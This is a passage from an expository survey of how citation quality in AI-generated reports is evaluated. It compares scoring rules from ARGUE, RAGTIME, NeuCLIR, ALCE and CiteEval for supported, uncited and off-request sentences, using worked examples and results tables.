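TREC judged documents separately partly for practical reasons. NeuCLIR allowed up to two citations per sentence in 2024, but Lawrie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether two documents that each partially supported a sentence would fully support it together. They had grouped the work by document, so an assessor judged all the sentences that cited a document against that document alone. RAGTIME also grouped the work by document, and divided it by language as well. If a sentence cited both a Chinese document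 and a Russian one, the assessor who read the Chinese might not have been able to read the Russian.

Separate judging lets readers open any one of the cited documents and check the whole sentence. But a report is supposed to bring together information from different documents, and this rule discourages sentences that do so. Joint judging suits reports better if the evaluator limits the number of citations per sentence. Otherwise, a system could cite 50 documents and leave the reader to find the relevant one. ALCE allows at most three citations per statement.

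### How much text each citation covers

The evaluator also has to decide how much text one citation points to. ALCE uses passages of 100 words, partly because people can check them more easily than whole web pages. TREC's reports cite whole news stories, which in RAGTIME's English collection average about 3,100 characters. Citing a single sentence might seem even better, since the reader would have almost nothing to search.

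In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can cite that precisely. They gave four models (8 billion to 120 billion parameters) complete documents divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered 585 questions and cited chunks by number. A model judge scored each statement on the share of its cited chunks that were relevant and on how well the chunks together supported it. The statement's final score was the harmonic mean of the two (F1).

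Larger chunks give the judge more text in which to find support, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, such as one citing eight separate sentences and one citing a single chunk of eight. They made 16 comparisons, one for each model at each of four amounts of text. The best chunk size was four or eight sentences in 12 of them and larger in the other four. When Llama-70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences per statement, it scored 0.372 with single-sentence chunks and 0.667 with chunks of eight. Chunk size hardly affected whether the answers were correct.

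Part of this gain may come from the scoring. A chunk counts as relevant if any of it is relevant, so a chunk of eight sentences is more likely to count than a single sentence. Wang and colleagues reply that joint support doesn't benefit from this leniency, and that it peaked before the largest chunk size in 15 of the 16 comparisons. That is good evidence that very large chunks do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from one sentence to four or eight comes from the lenient scoring.

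The results still matter for comparing systems, because chunk size can change the ranking. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored 0.536 with two-sentence chunks, ahead of Llama-70B at 0.398 and GPT-120B at 0.393. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than Llama-8B.

The best chunk size also depended on the task. For statements citing that same amount of text, Llama-70B did best with 4-sentence chunks on questions that combine separate facts and with 16-sentence chunks on summaries of government reports. ALCE's 100-word passages, perhaps five sentences each, are close to the sizes that usually worked best.

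Whether short citations make checking easier for people remains an open question, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure. Their data gives some reason for doubt. When models had to cite single sentences and used 8 to 15 of them, they cited about nine per statement, and the judge found only 30–39% relevant. A reader would have to look up about nine scattered sentences, mostly irrelevant. While annotating a sample themselves, Wang and colleagues had the impression that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that with 16 or more, the effort went into finding the relevant part.

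### Whether a better source was available

All these rules judge a citation only by the text it points to. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this isn't enough, because the evaluator can't tell whether the system had a better source to cite. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, so the citation passes an entailment test, even if the system had also retrieved a physics book.

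Under a yes/no rule, a citation that supports only part of a sentence can get the lowest score, even if no better source exists. Xu and colleagues point out that such a citation still helps a reader more than no citation.

They therefore had annotators read all ten passages that a system had retrieved, not just the ones it cited. For each sentence that drew on those passages, the annotators marked citations to remove or add, gave a reason for each change, and then rated the sentence's citations from 1 to 5. They did this for 1,200 answers from four models. About 62% of the ratings were 5 and 10% were 1, so more than a quarter were in between, and a yes/no test can't make those distinctions. Of the annotators' decisions about individual citations, 11.3% were to add missing evidence and 6.7% to add a more credible source.

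Xu and colleagues then built an automatic version and compared its ratings of individual sentences with the human ones. The correlation was 0.73, against 0.41 for a yes/no entailment metric similar to ALCE's. The comparison gives their metric an advantage, because the annotators followed guidelines based on the same principles. Another metric, which used GPT-4o to judge support without considering the uncited passages, reached 0.61, so much of the improvement over the entailment metric is possible without them.

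Judging the alternatives also requires a record of what the system retrieved, which commercial products often don't show. In ARGUE, Mayfield and colleagues allow a similar check, in which evaluators ask whether a skilled author in the field would have included the citation. Evaluators need this check less when they trust every document in their collection than when the reports cite the open web.

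### Working links that don't support the claim

Many citations to pages on the open web fail even the basic support check. Onweller and colleagues compared 14 models by giving research agents 130 questions that required several sources. A program fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The model answered yes or no to each question, with no as the answer if a fact was missing from the page or uncertain.

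| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 closed models, links worked at least 94% of the time and led to pages on the right topic at least 80% of the time, but the models scored much lower on whether those pages supported the sentences citing them. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages could therefore mistakenly conclude that the report is well sourced. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a separate test of research agents on 100 tasks, in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

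Onweller and colleagues also raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150 for two of the agents. Support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Links still worked and pages were still on topic more than 92% of the time. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to combine accurately.

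The scoring rules may explain part of these low figures. The program compares each sentence with each cited page separately, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages can fail on both, as in RAGTIME. The parser also applies a citation to earlier uncited sentences, so it can pair a sentence with a page that the agent never meant to cite for it. An agent that searches more may also combine sources more often, and comparing each page separately would then exaggerate the decline.

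The number of questions behind each score is also uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, produced a cited report for 83.3% of its questions, but no whole number of questions out of 130 gives that percentage. The models tested were those available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, Onweller and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini by the same rules and found support twice as often for Opus, so neither the parser nor separate judging can easily explain the gap between models.

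## Uncited sentences: which need a source and what a missing one costs

An evaluator has no document to compare an uncited sentence with, and so must decide whether the sentence needed a source and, if so, how much to penalise the omission. These decisions can affect the score more than the support check does. In one RAGTIME report, ten of the 15 sentences have no citation, and the report's score can range from 0.33 to 1.0 depending on how the evaluator treats them.

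### Which sentences need a citation

Mayfield and colleagues require a citation for every "substantive" sentence but leave the definition of "substantive" to each evaluation. They exempt introductions, background that reflects the request, and summaries of cited sentences. These exemptions make sense from the reader's point of view. A councillor who asks why a bridge closed already knows that it closed, and a reader who doubts a summary can check the sources of the sentences it summarises.

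Liu and colleagues take a much stricter view. In early 2023 they collected responses from four search engines that answer in prose with citations, and paid 34 people to judge them. The annotators first removed sentences that were not "verification-worthy". Every statement about the external world counted as verification-worthy, including "The sky is blue", because something obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Under the guidelines, even a statement of how many breaths LeBron James took in February 2023 needed a source because it is either true or false, although hardly anyone could provide one.

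Questions, commands, hypothetical statements and sentences about the speaker were exempt from needing a citation. "The moon landing was staged" therefore needed one, but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" did not. Exempting statements of belief would be risky in a score for reports, because a system could avoid needing a source by phrasing its claims as beliefs.

Wikipedia is in between. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check all material against reliable sources, but its editors don't put a citation on every sentence. For *Citation Needed* (2019), Redi, Morgan and colleagues studied the rules of the English, French and Italian editions and asked 36 editors to explain their decisions. They identified eight reasons for adding a citation and five for leaving one out. For example, editors cite sources for quotations, statistics and controversial claims, but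 don't need to for common knowledge, the plot of the book an article is about, or a claim referenced elsewhere in the article.

The three approaches give different answers for the footbridge report:

| Uncited sentence | ARGUE | Liu and colleagues | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harwick footbridge is closed. (The request mentions this.) | No source needed | Source needed | Source needed |
| Rust weakens steel. | Evaluator decides | Source needed | No source needed |
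| Rust forced the closure, and the repair will cost £400,000. (An opening summary, with sources further down.) | No source needed | Source needed | No source needed |
| The work will take eight months. | Source needed | Source needed | Source needed |

Liu and colleagues' criterion is the easiest to apply, because the annotator doesn't have to guess what the reader knows or look for a source elsewhere in the text. But it treats a harmless summary the same as a new, unsourced figure. ARGUE's exemptions suit long reports better, because they need introductions and conclusions.

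How strictly to require citations also depends on the subject. In TREC's BioGen track, which covers biomedical questions, systems must attribute each statement to specific documents, according to *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026). A strict requirement is easier to justify there than in a report on box-office records, because a reader may act on an unsourced medical claim.

A sample answer from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes from documents that a search has found, shows a weakness in ARGUE's exemption for summaries. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes the answer, which is about how Taylor Swift's age has affected her relationships. The answer's first two sentences and its last have no citations. The first restates the question's premise, so ARGUE would probably excuse it.

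The last sentence credits Swift's growing maturity with helping her to handle relationships. ARGUE exempts a summary from needing a citation if the sentences it summarises have citations, even if those citations are bad. It would probably exempt this sentence, because another sentence, apparently from the same answer, makes a similar claim and has a citation. But a human judge found that the cited passage didn't support that other sentence at all. The evaluator would penalise the cited sentence, but not the unsupported conclusion at the end of the answer.

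### How well people agree on which sentences need one

Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 250 responses to measure agreement. Pairs of annotators agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a sentence was verification-worthy, but only 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. Deciding which sentences need a source therefore looks like the easier task.

The agreement figure probably overstates how easy it is to tell which sentences need a citation. The annotation tool automatically marked every sentence that had a citation as verification-worthy. If the figure includes those sentences, the annotators had no chance to disagree about them. The guidelines also told annotators to expect most sentences to need a citation. If 95% of sentences did, two annotators marking sentences at random at that rate would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

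Annotators would probably agree less often under criteria that exempt more sentences, because they would have more chances to disagree about which ones are exempt. When 35 Wikipedia editors labelled sentences from the encyclopedia's best articles, they marked 255 as needing a citation and 80, nearly a quarter of the total, as not needing one. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that almost every sentence in their responses was verification-worthy. The texts were different, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

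Redi and colleagues also trained a model to predict which Wikipedia sentences need a citation, and it reached a high F1 score of 0.9. That score mostly measures how well the model predicts where editors put citations, because the training data labelled cited sentences as needing a citation and uncited sentences in paragraphs without any citations as not needing one. Editors don't always follow the citation policy. Earlier research cited by Redi and colleagues found that editors mainly add citations to protect information they expect others to remove. A model trained on their habits may therefore predict that a dubious claim needs no citation if nobody has challenged it.

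ARGUE seems to have no comparable figure. When Walden and colleagues tested Auto-ARGUE on the 2024 NeuCLIR reports, they used a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) to determine which uncited sentences needed a source and which repeated an earlier claim. The human assessors judged only sentence support and nugget recall. At RAGTIME, Lawrie and colleagues' four phases of human assessment covered document relevance, nugget writing, citation support and nugget matching, but not whether an uncited sentence needed a source.

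Auto-ARGUE and the assessors ranked systems similarly at NeuCLIR, but this doesn't show whether the program correctly decides which uncited sentences need no source. If most systems cite nearly everything, Auto-ARGUE could make many mistakes about uncited sentences without changing the ranking much. Those mistakes would matter more to a developer using the program to find faults in a single report.

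### Four rules for counting uncited sentences

Evaluators can treat uncited sentences in four ways. In the formulas below, *c* is the number of sentences whose citations support them, and *u* is the number whose citations don't support them. Among the uncited sentences, *m* is the number that need a source, and *e* is the number the evaluator excuses. For now, *c* includes every supported sentence, whether or not the user asked for its content.

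| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave out every uncited sentence | c / (c + u) |
| Penalise every uncited sentence | c / (c + u + m + e) |
| Penalise only those that need a source | c / (c + u + m) |
| As above, but count excused sentences as successes | (c + e) / (c + u + m + e) |

The first two rules depend only on whether a sentence has a citation, so every evaluator who applies them treats uncited sentences the same way. The other two require someone to decide which sentences need a source. Their scores always lie between the score for penalising every uncited sentence and 1.0. Counting excused sentences as successes never gives a lower score than leaving them out, because it adds the same number to the top and bottom of a fraction that is at most 1.

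Thakur and colleagues applied both of the first two rules to 45 submissions on 36 topics at the 2024 RAG track. A judge scored each citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the average of these scores. Weighted recall is their sum divided by the number of sentences in the answer, so every uncited sentence counts as 0, even if it is only an introduction.

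In their example, an answer has three sentences. A passage partially supports the first, another passage fully supports the second, and the third cites nothing:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but to save money the judges checked only the first. For a single answer, the two measures therefore differ only because of uncited sentences:

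weighted recall = weighted precision × share of sentences with a citation

In the example, 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. If every sentence had a citation, the two scores would be identical. Weighted precision can't penalise citing too much when judges check only one citation per sentence, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as such a penalty. A system could add 19 irrelevant citations after a good one without lowering its score.

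The example doesn't specify what the third sentence says, because neither measure depends on it. Under the other two rules, it matters a great deal:

| Rule | Third sentence needs a source | Third sentence doesn't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out every uncited sentence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Penalise every uncited sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalise only those that need a source | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Count excused sentences as successes | 0.5 | 0.83 |

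Like ARGUE, Liu and colleagues penalise uncited sentences only if they need a source, but the two disagree about which sentences need one. The last rule follows from the looser reading of Mayfield and colleagues' definition of precision.

Some researchers choose how to treat uncited statements based on what they are measuring. Wang and colleagues took their questions from LongBench-Cite, a benchmark that *LongCite* (2024) introduced for answers with citations to long documents. They left uncited statements out of their main comparison of chunk sizes, since these have no cited chunk to measure, but included them in their overall averages. Leaving them out is sensible for an experiment on chunk size, but a ranking of systems based only on cited statements would not show how much each system leaves without a source.

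### Three reports with perfect citations

In NIST's results for a RAGTIME run called lg_e2_3q5r3l, the reports on topics 1015, 1016 and 1017 each have 15 sentences, and the automatic judge found that every citation supported its sentence. The reports differ only in how many sentences have citations and how the judge classified the rest.

| | Topic 1015 | Topic 1016 | Topic 1017 |
|---|---|---|---|
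| Supported sentences | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Uncited, source needed | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Uncited, excused | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Score if the evaluator:** | | | |
| leaves out every uncited sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| penalises every uncited sentence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| penalises only those that need a source | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| counts excused sentences as successes | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

For topic 1015, the first score is also the report's citation support, since all six citations in its five cited sentences support those sentences (6/6). NIST's sentence support is 5/11, or 0.45, because it penalises only the uncited sentences that need a source.

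Ignoring uncited sentences is misleading here because it gives the reports on topics 1015 and 1017 the same perfect score. The 1015 report gives no source for six claims that need one, whereas a reader of the 1017 report can trace everything that matters, if the judge is right. Penalising every uncited sentence separates the two, but it takes 0.4 off the better report, 1017, for six sentences that the judge considered harmless. Penalising only the sentences that need a source comes closest to what a reader would think of the two reports.

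However, that rule depends on the judge deciding correctly which sentences need a source. Topics 1015 and 1016 appear to be the same request with different length limits, and both reports have five supported sentences. The judge found six missing citations in one and five in the other, so they scored 0.45 and 0.50. On topic 1015, the score would have been 5/15, or 0.33, if the judge had decided that all ten uncited sentences needed a source, and 5/5 if it had decided that none did. Liu and colleagues' criterion would probably give a score close to 0.33, because almost all sentences in a news report are about the external world.

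Counting excused sentences as successes makes the score a misleading measure of how well a report supports its claims. Of the nine successes on topic 1015, four are sentences that nobody compared with any document. Ten more introductory sentences would raise the score from 9/15 (0.60) to 19/25 (0.76), even though the same six claims would still have no source. A developer might still want this rule when training a system to recognise where citations belong, since leaving one off an introduction is then a correct decision.

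Leaving an answer uncited can lower a report's nugget coverage as well as its sentence support. The report on topic 1015 covered none of the 12 nuggets. Some of its six uncited sentences may have contained correct answers that earned no credit, but the published counts don't show whether any did.

If none of the five supported sentences answers a nugget, ARGUE's original precision ignores all five and penalises the six sentences with missing citations, giving 0/6. The same report therefore has perfect citation support, a sentence support of 0.45 and a precision of zero.

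### How the choice of rule changed a ranking

Liu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of rule can affect a comparison of systems. They sent each of four search engines 1,450 queries, ranging from everyday Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They calculated the share of citations that supported their sentences, which uncited sentences don't affect, and the share of verification-worthy sentences that had full support.

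| Search engine | Citations that support their sentence | Verification-worthy sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Bing Chat ranks first by a wide margin for the share of its citations that are sound, but third for the share of its sentences that are fully supported. YouChat ranks last on both, though the first measure barely shows how far behind it is. Nearly two-thirds of its citations were sound, yet only about one sentence in nine had full support, because it often gave no citation. These are early products, and current systems cite much more consistently, though the first measure would still not reflect the missing citations of any system that cites carefully but rarely.

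The annotators' ratings did not reveal the missing sources. They rated how helpful each response was before they saw its citations, and YouChat got the highest average, 4.62 out of 5, while Bing Chat got the lowest, 4.34. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern, but the ratings suggest that asking people whether they like a report is a poor way to find missing sources.

Missing citations can also be a sign that the search went badly. Sentences were fully supported less often for the exam questions (44.3%) than for Google queries with a long answer on Wikipedia (58.5%). Liu and colleagues suspect that when a system finds no page that answers the question, it writes sentences without a source. If so, ignoring uncited sentences when scoring removes some of the best evidence of failed searches.

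Liu and colleagues credited a citation only to the sentence that contained it, so some citations that seem to be missing may just be in an unexpected place. An evaluator who penalises missing citations should tell participants in advance where citations have to go or, with commercial products, look for a nearby source before applying the penalty.

### Why ARGUE penalises only the first appearance

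If a report repeats an unsourced claim, ARGUE penalises only the first instance. Mayfield and colleagues state this rule but don't explain it. Martin and colleagues describe it as an exemption, on the grounds that a sentence repeating earlier information doesn't need a citation. The rule can also be explained as a way to count each fault only once. This explanation is more convincing because it still works when the original claim has no source.

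A report with ten rewarded sentences and one unsourced claim has a precision of 10/11, or 0.91. If the report repeats the claim in a section summary, the conclusion and a closing list, and the evaluator penalises every occurrence, precision falls to 10/14, or 0.71, even though the system has still made only one mistake. Penalising every occurrence would make the score depend partly on how often a report restates its points, and would give systems a reason to leave out conclusions that readers find useful.

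Wikipedia's version is stricter, since it excuses a repeated claim only if the article has a reference for it somewhere. Under that rule, the evaluator would penalise both unsourced sentences about the eight-month repair in the footbridge report, and precision would fall from 2/5 to 2/6, or 0.33.

Wikipedia also differs on where a repeated claim needs its source. When a claim appears in both an article's opening section and its main text, editors normally cite it only in the main text. A report in that style could score badly under ARGUE. For example, it might open with five uncited sentences and then make the same points in 20 rewarded sentences. Precision is 20/20 if the judge recognises the opening as a summary of cited sentences, but 20/25, or 0.8, if the judge treats those five sentences as new claims.

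Deciding what counts as the same claim is also difficult. In Mayfield and colleagues' film report, sentence 15 is supposed to be a repeat, but it says that *Avatar* took advantage of a "re-release trend in China", while the earlier sentences mention only *Avatar*'s own re-release. Sentence 8, another supposed repeat, adds that Marvel wanted to attract both new and existing audiences. If the evaluator penalised these two sentences as new claims, the report's precision would drop from 1.0 to 5/7, or 0.71. Models often change a claim slightly when they restate it, and a lenient judge will miss cases where the restatement claims more than the original.

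The rule is also uneven, because it applies only to sentences without citations. A report that repeats a claim with a citation can earn a reward each time if the citation supports the claim, as the film report did with three sentences about the Chinese re-release, and gets a penalty each time if it doesn't. Repeating the claim without a citation brings no penalty after the first occurrence. A system that isn't sure of its source therefore scores better by leaving the citation off when it repeats a claim, although a citation that readers could check would serve them better.

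Counting each unsourced claim once is still reasonable for ranking systems, because every such claim lowers the score and repeating it in a long conclusion doesn't lower the score again. Wikipedia's condition is better for someone deciding whether to rely on a particular report, who may read only the conclusion and needs to know whether the report gives a source for those claims anywhere.

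## Properly cited sentences that the request did not call for

A sentence can be properly cited and still be useless to the person who requested the report, like the one about the railway station in the footbridge report. An evaluator can ignore, reward or penalise such a sentence.

### How the three treatments change the score

ARGUE ignores properly cited sentences that the request did not call for (outcome 2). Auto-ARGUE and RAGTIME report sentence support, a metric that counts these sentences as successes because it depends only on whether the citations support the sentence. A third treatment penalises them as much as unsupported sentences.

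Suppose a report has 5 rewarded and 5 penalised sentences, so it scores 0.50 under all three treatments. The system then adds 10 off-request sentences, each with a citation that supports it. In the formulas, *r* is the number of rewarded sentences, *p* is the number of penalised sentences and *k* is the number of supported off-request sentences.

| Treatment of off-request sentences | Formula | Score after adding 10 |
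|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | r / (r + p) | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Count them as successes | (r + k) / (r + p + k) | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Count them against the report | r / (r + p + k) | 5/20 = 0.25 |

The new sentences correct none of the five faults, yet they raise the score by 50% under the second treatment and halve it under the third. With 40 new sentences, the scores would be 0.90 under the second treatment and 0.10 under the third. The gap between the two scores is always k/(r + p + k), the share of scored sentences that are off-request. If an evaluator publishes both scores, readers can subtract one from the other to find this share.

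The choice can reverse a ranking. At NeuCLIR in 2024, Lawrie and colleagues published an ARGUE score, which ignores off-request sentences, alongside sentence support, which counts them as successes. Two runs from the University of Waterloo, rfused_rgn_gpt4o and rfused_rgn_l70b, changed places in all three languages:

| Language of the documents | ARGUE score: gpt4o | ARGUE score: l70b | Sentence support: gpt4o | Sentence support: l70b |
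|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.348 | 0.376 | 0.594 | 0.433 |
| Persian | 0.304 | 0.463 | 0.572 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.536 | 0.527 |

Some of these differences are small, and each score is an average over only about 20 requests, so the table can't establish which run is better. But a developer would choose a different run depending on which of the two measures they used.

### Nuggets as one person's opinion

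The case for ignoring off-request sentences is that nuggets are opinions. Mayfield and colleagues compare them to relevance judgments in search evaluation, where people disagree so much about which documents are relevant that the person who wrote the topic should decide. The evaluator therefore uses that person's opinion, but other opinions may still be reasonable.

There is good evidence that people's choices differ. Mayfield and colleagues cite work by Donna Harman and Paul Over, who found marked differences between the reference summaries that different people wrote for an earlier NIST evaluation.

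Lists of nuggets can differ just as much. *DoGMaTiQ* compares ten questions that assessors wrote about the Murchison meteorite with questions that a program generated for the same request. Only two of the human questions asked for the same information as their closest generated match. The other eight pairs covered many of the same subjects, but often with a different focus. For example, one human question asked about organic compounds, while its generated match asked about sugars. A report written to satisfy one list could contain many sentences that would be off-request under the other.

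These differences matter less when ranking systems, because they partly average out over many requests. *DoGMaTiQ* ranked the RAGTIME runs by nugget recall, once with the human lists and once with the generated ones, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.73. Scores on individual requests varied much more. The assessor's choice of nuggets is therefore a bigger concern when judging a single report than when comparing systems.

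### The crucial facts that NeuCLIR's nuggets missed

NeuCLIR provides a direct test of whether off-request sentences contain information that the assessor should have asked for. After reviewing their questions, the assessors read the sentences of the submitted reports. If a sentence answered no question on the list, they could label its content crucial, on topic but unnecessary, or irrelevant. They didn't know whether the sentence had a citation. Lawrie and colleagues then counted the crucial and unnecessary facts that had support from a cited document:

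| Average per assessed report | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial facts missing from the list | 1.57 | 1.89 | 0.55 |
| On-topic but unnecessary facts | 1.97 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Crucial facts as a share of both | 44% | 33% | 12% |

The assessors left some facts off their lists that they considered crucial once they saw them. Penalising every off-request sentence would punish systems for finding those facts. But the assessors considered most of the additional facts unnecessary, and the crucial share would be even lower if irrelevant sentences were also counted.

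Suppose a report has six rewarded sentences, two penalised ones and six additional ones. Of the additional sentences, two each state a missed crucial fact and four each state an unnecessary one, which is close to the Persian averages. The report scores 6/8 = 0.75 if the evaluator ignores the additional sentences, 12/14 = 0.86 if the evaluator counts them as successes, and 6/14 = 0.43 if the evaluator counts them against the report.

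If the evaluator corrected the list and rewarded the two crucial facts, the score would depend on whether unnecessary facts do harm. If they do none, the corrected score is 8/10 = 0.80, and ignoring all six comes closest to it. If they are a fault, the corrected score is 8/14 = 0.57, and counting all six against the report comes slightly closer than ignoring them. The missed facts alone therefore don't determine which approach is better, because that also depends heavily on how much harm an unnecessary sentence does.

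A penalty would also lower a report's score when the assessor's list of documents has gaps. Sentence 6 of the film report says that Marvel's president confirmed plans to re-release *Avengers: Endgame* with unseen footage. This comes close to answering the third nugget, the question of what the studio did to help the film take the record. But the sentence cites document D101, which isn't on the assessor's list for that nugget. ARGUE ignores the sentence. If it instead counted both of the report's off-request sentences against the report, precision would fall from 1.0 to 5/7, or 0.71.

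Ignoring off-request sentences takes extra work, because the evaluator still has to check their citations. Mayfield and colleagues expect this to be the slowest part of human assessment, since the evaluator has to go back to the source for information that no nugget covers. An evaluator who counted every off-request sentence against the report could skip the check, because the sentence would lose credit whether or not its source supported it.

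### When a length limit restrains padding

If sentences that the request did not call for are not penalised, a system can add many of them on the chance that a few will match a nugget. Mayfield and colleagues suggest a maximum report length to discourage this.

A length limit works because padding then leaves less room for answers. In Lawrie and colleagues' statistics for RAGTIME, the University of Amsterdam's short reports averaged about 12 sentences in roughly 2,000 characters, the maximum for a short report. Requests averaged 16 nuggets, so each off-request sentence takes up space that the system could have used to answer one. The organisers also cut off reports at the limit, so padding near the beginning can push an answer out of the scored text.

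At the same sentence length, the 10,000-character limit for long reports leaves room for nearly 60 sentences, so a system could give each of the 16 nuggets its own sentence and still add more than 40 others. A commercial research agent may have no limit. Ignoring off-request sentences is therefore easier to defend for short reports than for long ones.

### The case for counting them against the report

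A reader has to get through the padding to find the answer. If the councillor receives 60 sentences and only four deal with the closure and repair, reading the other 56 takes time even if every one is accurate. Checking their citations may take more, since a careful reader can't always tell which claims are worth checking before opening the source. Mayfield and colleagues acknowledge that material from documents unrelated to the request can make a report less useful, but their scoring rule doesn't penalise it.

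Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that deep research systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up. This is only suggestive, because it comes from an initial qualitative analysis. If the finding holds, a score that ignores off-request sentences misses the more common fault.

Some sentences that the request did not call for cannot be excused as a difference of opinion. A report request can include a background section stating what the reader already knows, and Mayfield and colleagues say that the report need not include this information. A system that repeats it at length has failed to follow the request.

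The NeuCLIR labels suggest a fairer approach than penalising every off-request sentence. An evaluator could reward supported sentences that the assessor considers crucial, ignore those labelled unnecessary, and penalise those labelled irrelevant. But someone has to label the off-request sentences in every new report, whereas a fixed list of nuggets can be reused for years. For a one-off comparison of a few systems, the extra work seems worthwhile.

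### A run with almost perfect support and almost no answers

Counting off-request sentences as successes can give a very high score to reports that contain almost nothing the reader wanted to know. One example is duth-mlir-pybm25-report, a RAGTIME run submitted by the Democritus University of Thrace. Auto-ARGUE gave its short reports a sentence support of 0.971, the highest in the published results for short reports, which means that citations supported about 97% of the sentences that had or needed one. Their nugget coverage was 0.009, so they answered fewer than one nugget in 100.

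The human assessment was stricter, with a sentence support of 0.475 and a nugget coverage of 0.000. The run still had higher human-assessed support than las_ag_round_robin, a run from NC State University that scored 0.312 on support but had the highest human-assessed nugget coverage in the track, at 0.232. The two runs were in different tasks (one used only English documents and the other used documents in four languages), but a reader who saw only the support scores would prefer the run that covered no nuggets.

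A length limit would not have solved this problem. The Thrace team's short reports averaged about six sentences and 1,000 characters, half of what the limit allowed, but those sentences still didn't address the request.

ARGUE's original precision has a different problem with such a run. Judging by Auto-ARGUE's figures, most of the run's reports probably contained no sentence to reward and none to penalise. When every sentence in a report is ignored, precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Evaluators should decide in advance how to score such a report, and zero seems sensible because the reader got none of the requested information. The run's combined score in RAGTIME, which also includes nugget coverage, is only 0.017.

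### Measuring relevance separately

Evaluators can leave the support score unchanged and publish a separate measure of how much of the report addresses the request.

Citation relevance is the share of citations that point to a relevant document. NeuCLIR calls it "citation precision", as does LongEval, another evaluation campaign. The name is confusing because ALCE uses it for a measure of support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives LongEval's formula, in which *C* is the set of documents that the system cites for a query and *R* is the set that the organisers consider relevant:

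citation relevance = |C ∩ R| / |C|

The campaign then averages the result over all queries.

A high citation relevance score mainly shows that the system found and cited relevant documents. In the NeuCLIR tables, the best score was above 0.9 in each language, although the accompanying text gives the top scores as only about 0.3. The best Russian score, 0.927, belonged to rfused_rgn_gpt4o, whose sentence support was 0.536. The run nearly always cited relevant documents, but they often did not support its sentences.

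Two other measures use the nuggets directly. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, define them as follows:

nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the report

share of sentences with nuggets = sentences that mention a nugget / sentences in the report

The film report shows how far apart these measures can be:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARGUE precision | 5 rewarded / 5 rewarded or penalised | 1.00 |
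| Sentence support | 7 supported / 7 that have or need a citation | 1.00 |
| Citation relevance | 5 relevant documents / 6 cited | 0.83 |
| Share of sentences with nuggets | 5 / 16 | 0.31 |
| Nugget density | 3 / 16 | 0.19 |

Citation relevance gives credit for the document cited in sentence 2 because that document contains the date when *Avengers: Endgame* took the record. But the sentence uses the document for the film's revenue, which no nugget covers, so a citation can earn this credit even when its sentence is irrelevant.

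In the film report, nugget density is lower than the share of sentences with nuggets because three sentences answer the same question. In the five-sentence footbridge report, density is higher than the share because one sentence answers two nuggets, giving a density of 2/5 = 0.4 and a share of 1/5 = 0.2. Density is the better measure of how efficiently a report answers questions, since it counts both answers when a sentence combines two and counts a repeated answer only once.

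However, neither measure isolates off-request content. All 11 of the film report's sentences without a nugget lower both scores, but only two of them are off-request. An evaluator who wants to measure off-request content should count it directly.

In *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) used both support and relevance to compare systems on the NeuCLIR requests. Their system, Crucible, generates a list of questions and then looks for sentences that answer them. BulletPoints, one of the best systems at NeuCLIR in 2024, extracts facts from documents and groups them.

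| System | Citation support | Share of sentences with nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| BulletPoints | 0.835 | 0.468 |
| Crucible (basic version) | 0.595 | 0.805 |

BulletPoints is clearly ahead on support and Crucible on relevance. Auto-ARGUE produced these scores, and Crucible's developers knew how it worked, so the size of Crucible's lead on relevance deserves some caution. The scores still suggest improving the choice of facts in BulletPoints and the citations in Crucible.

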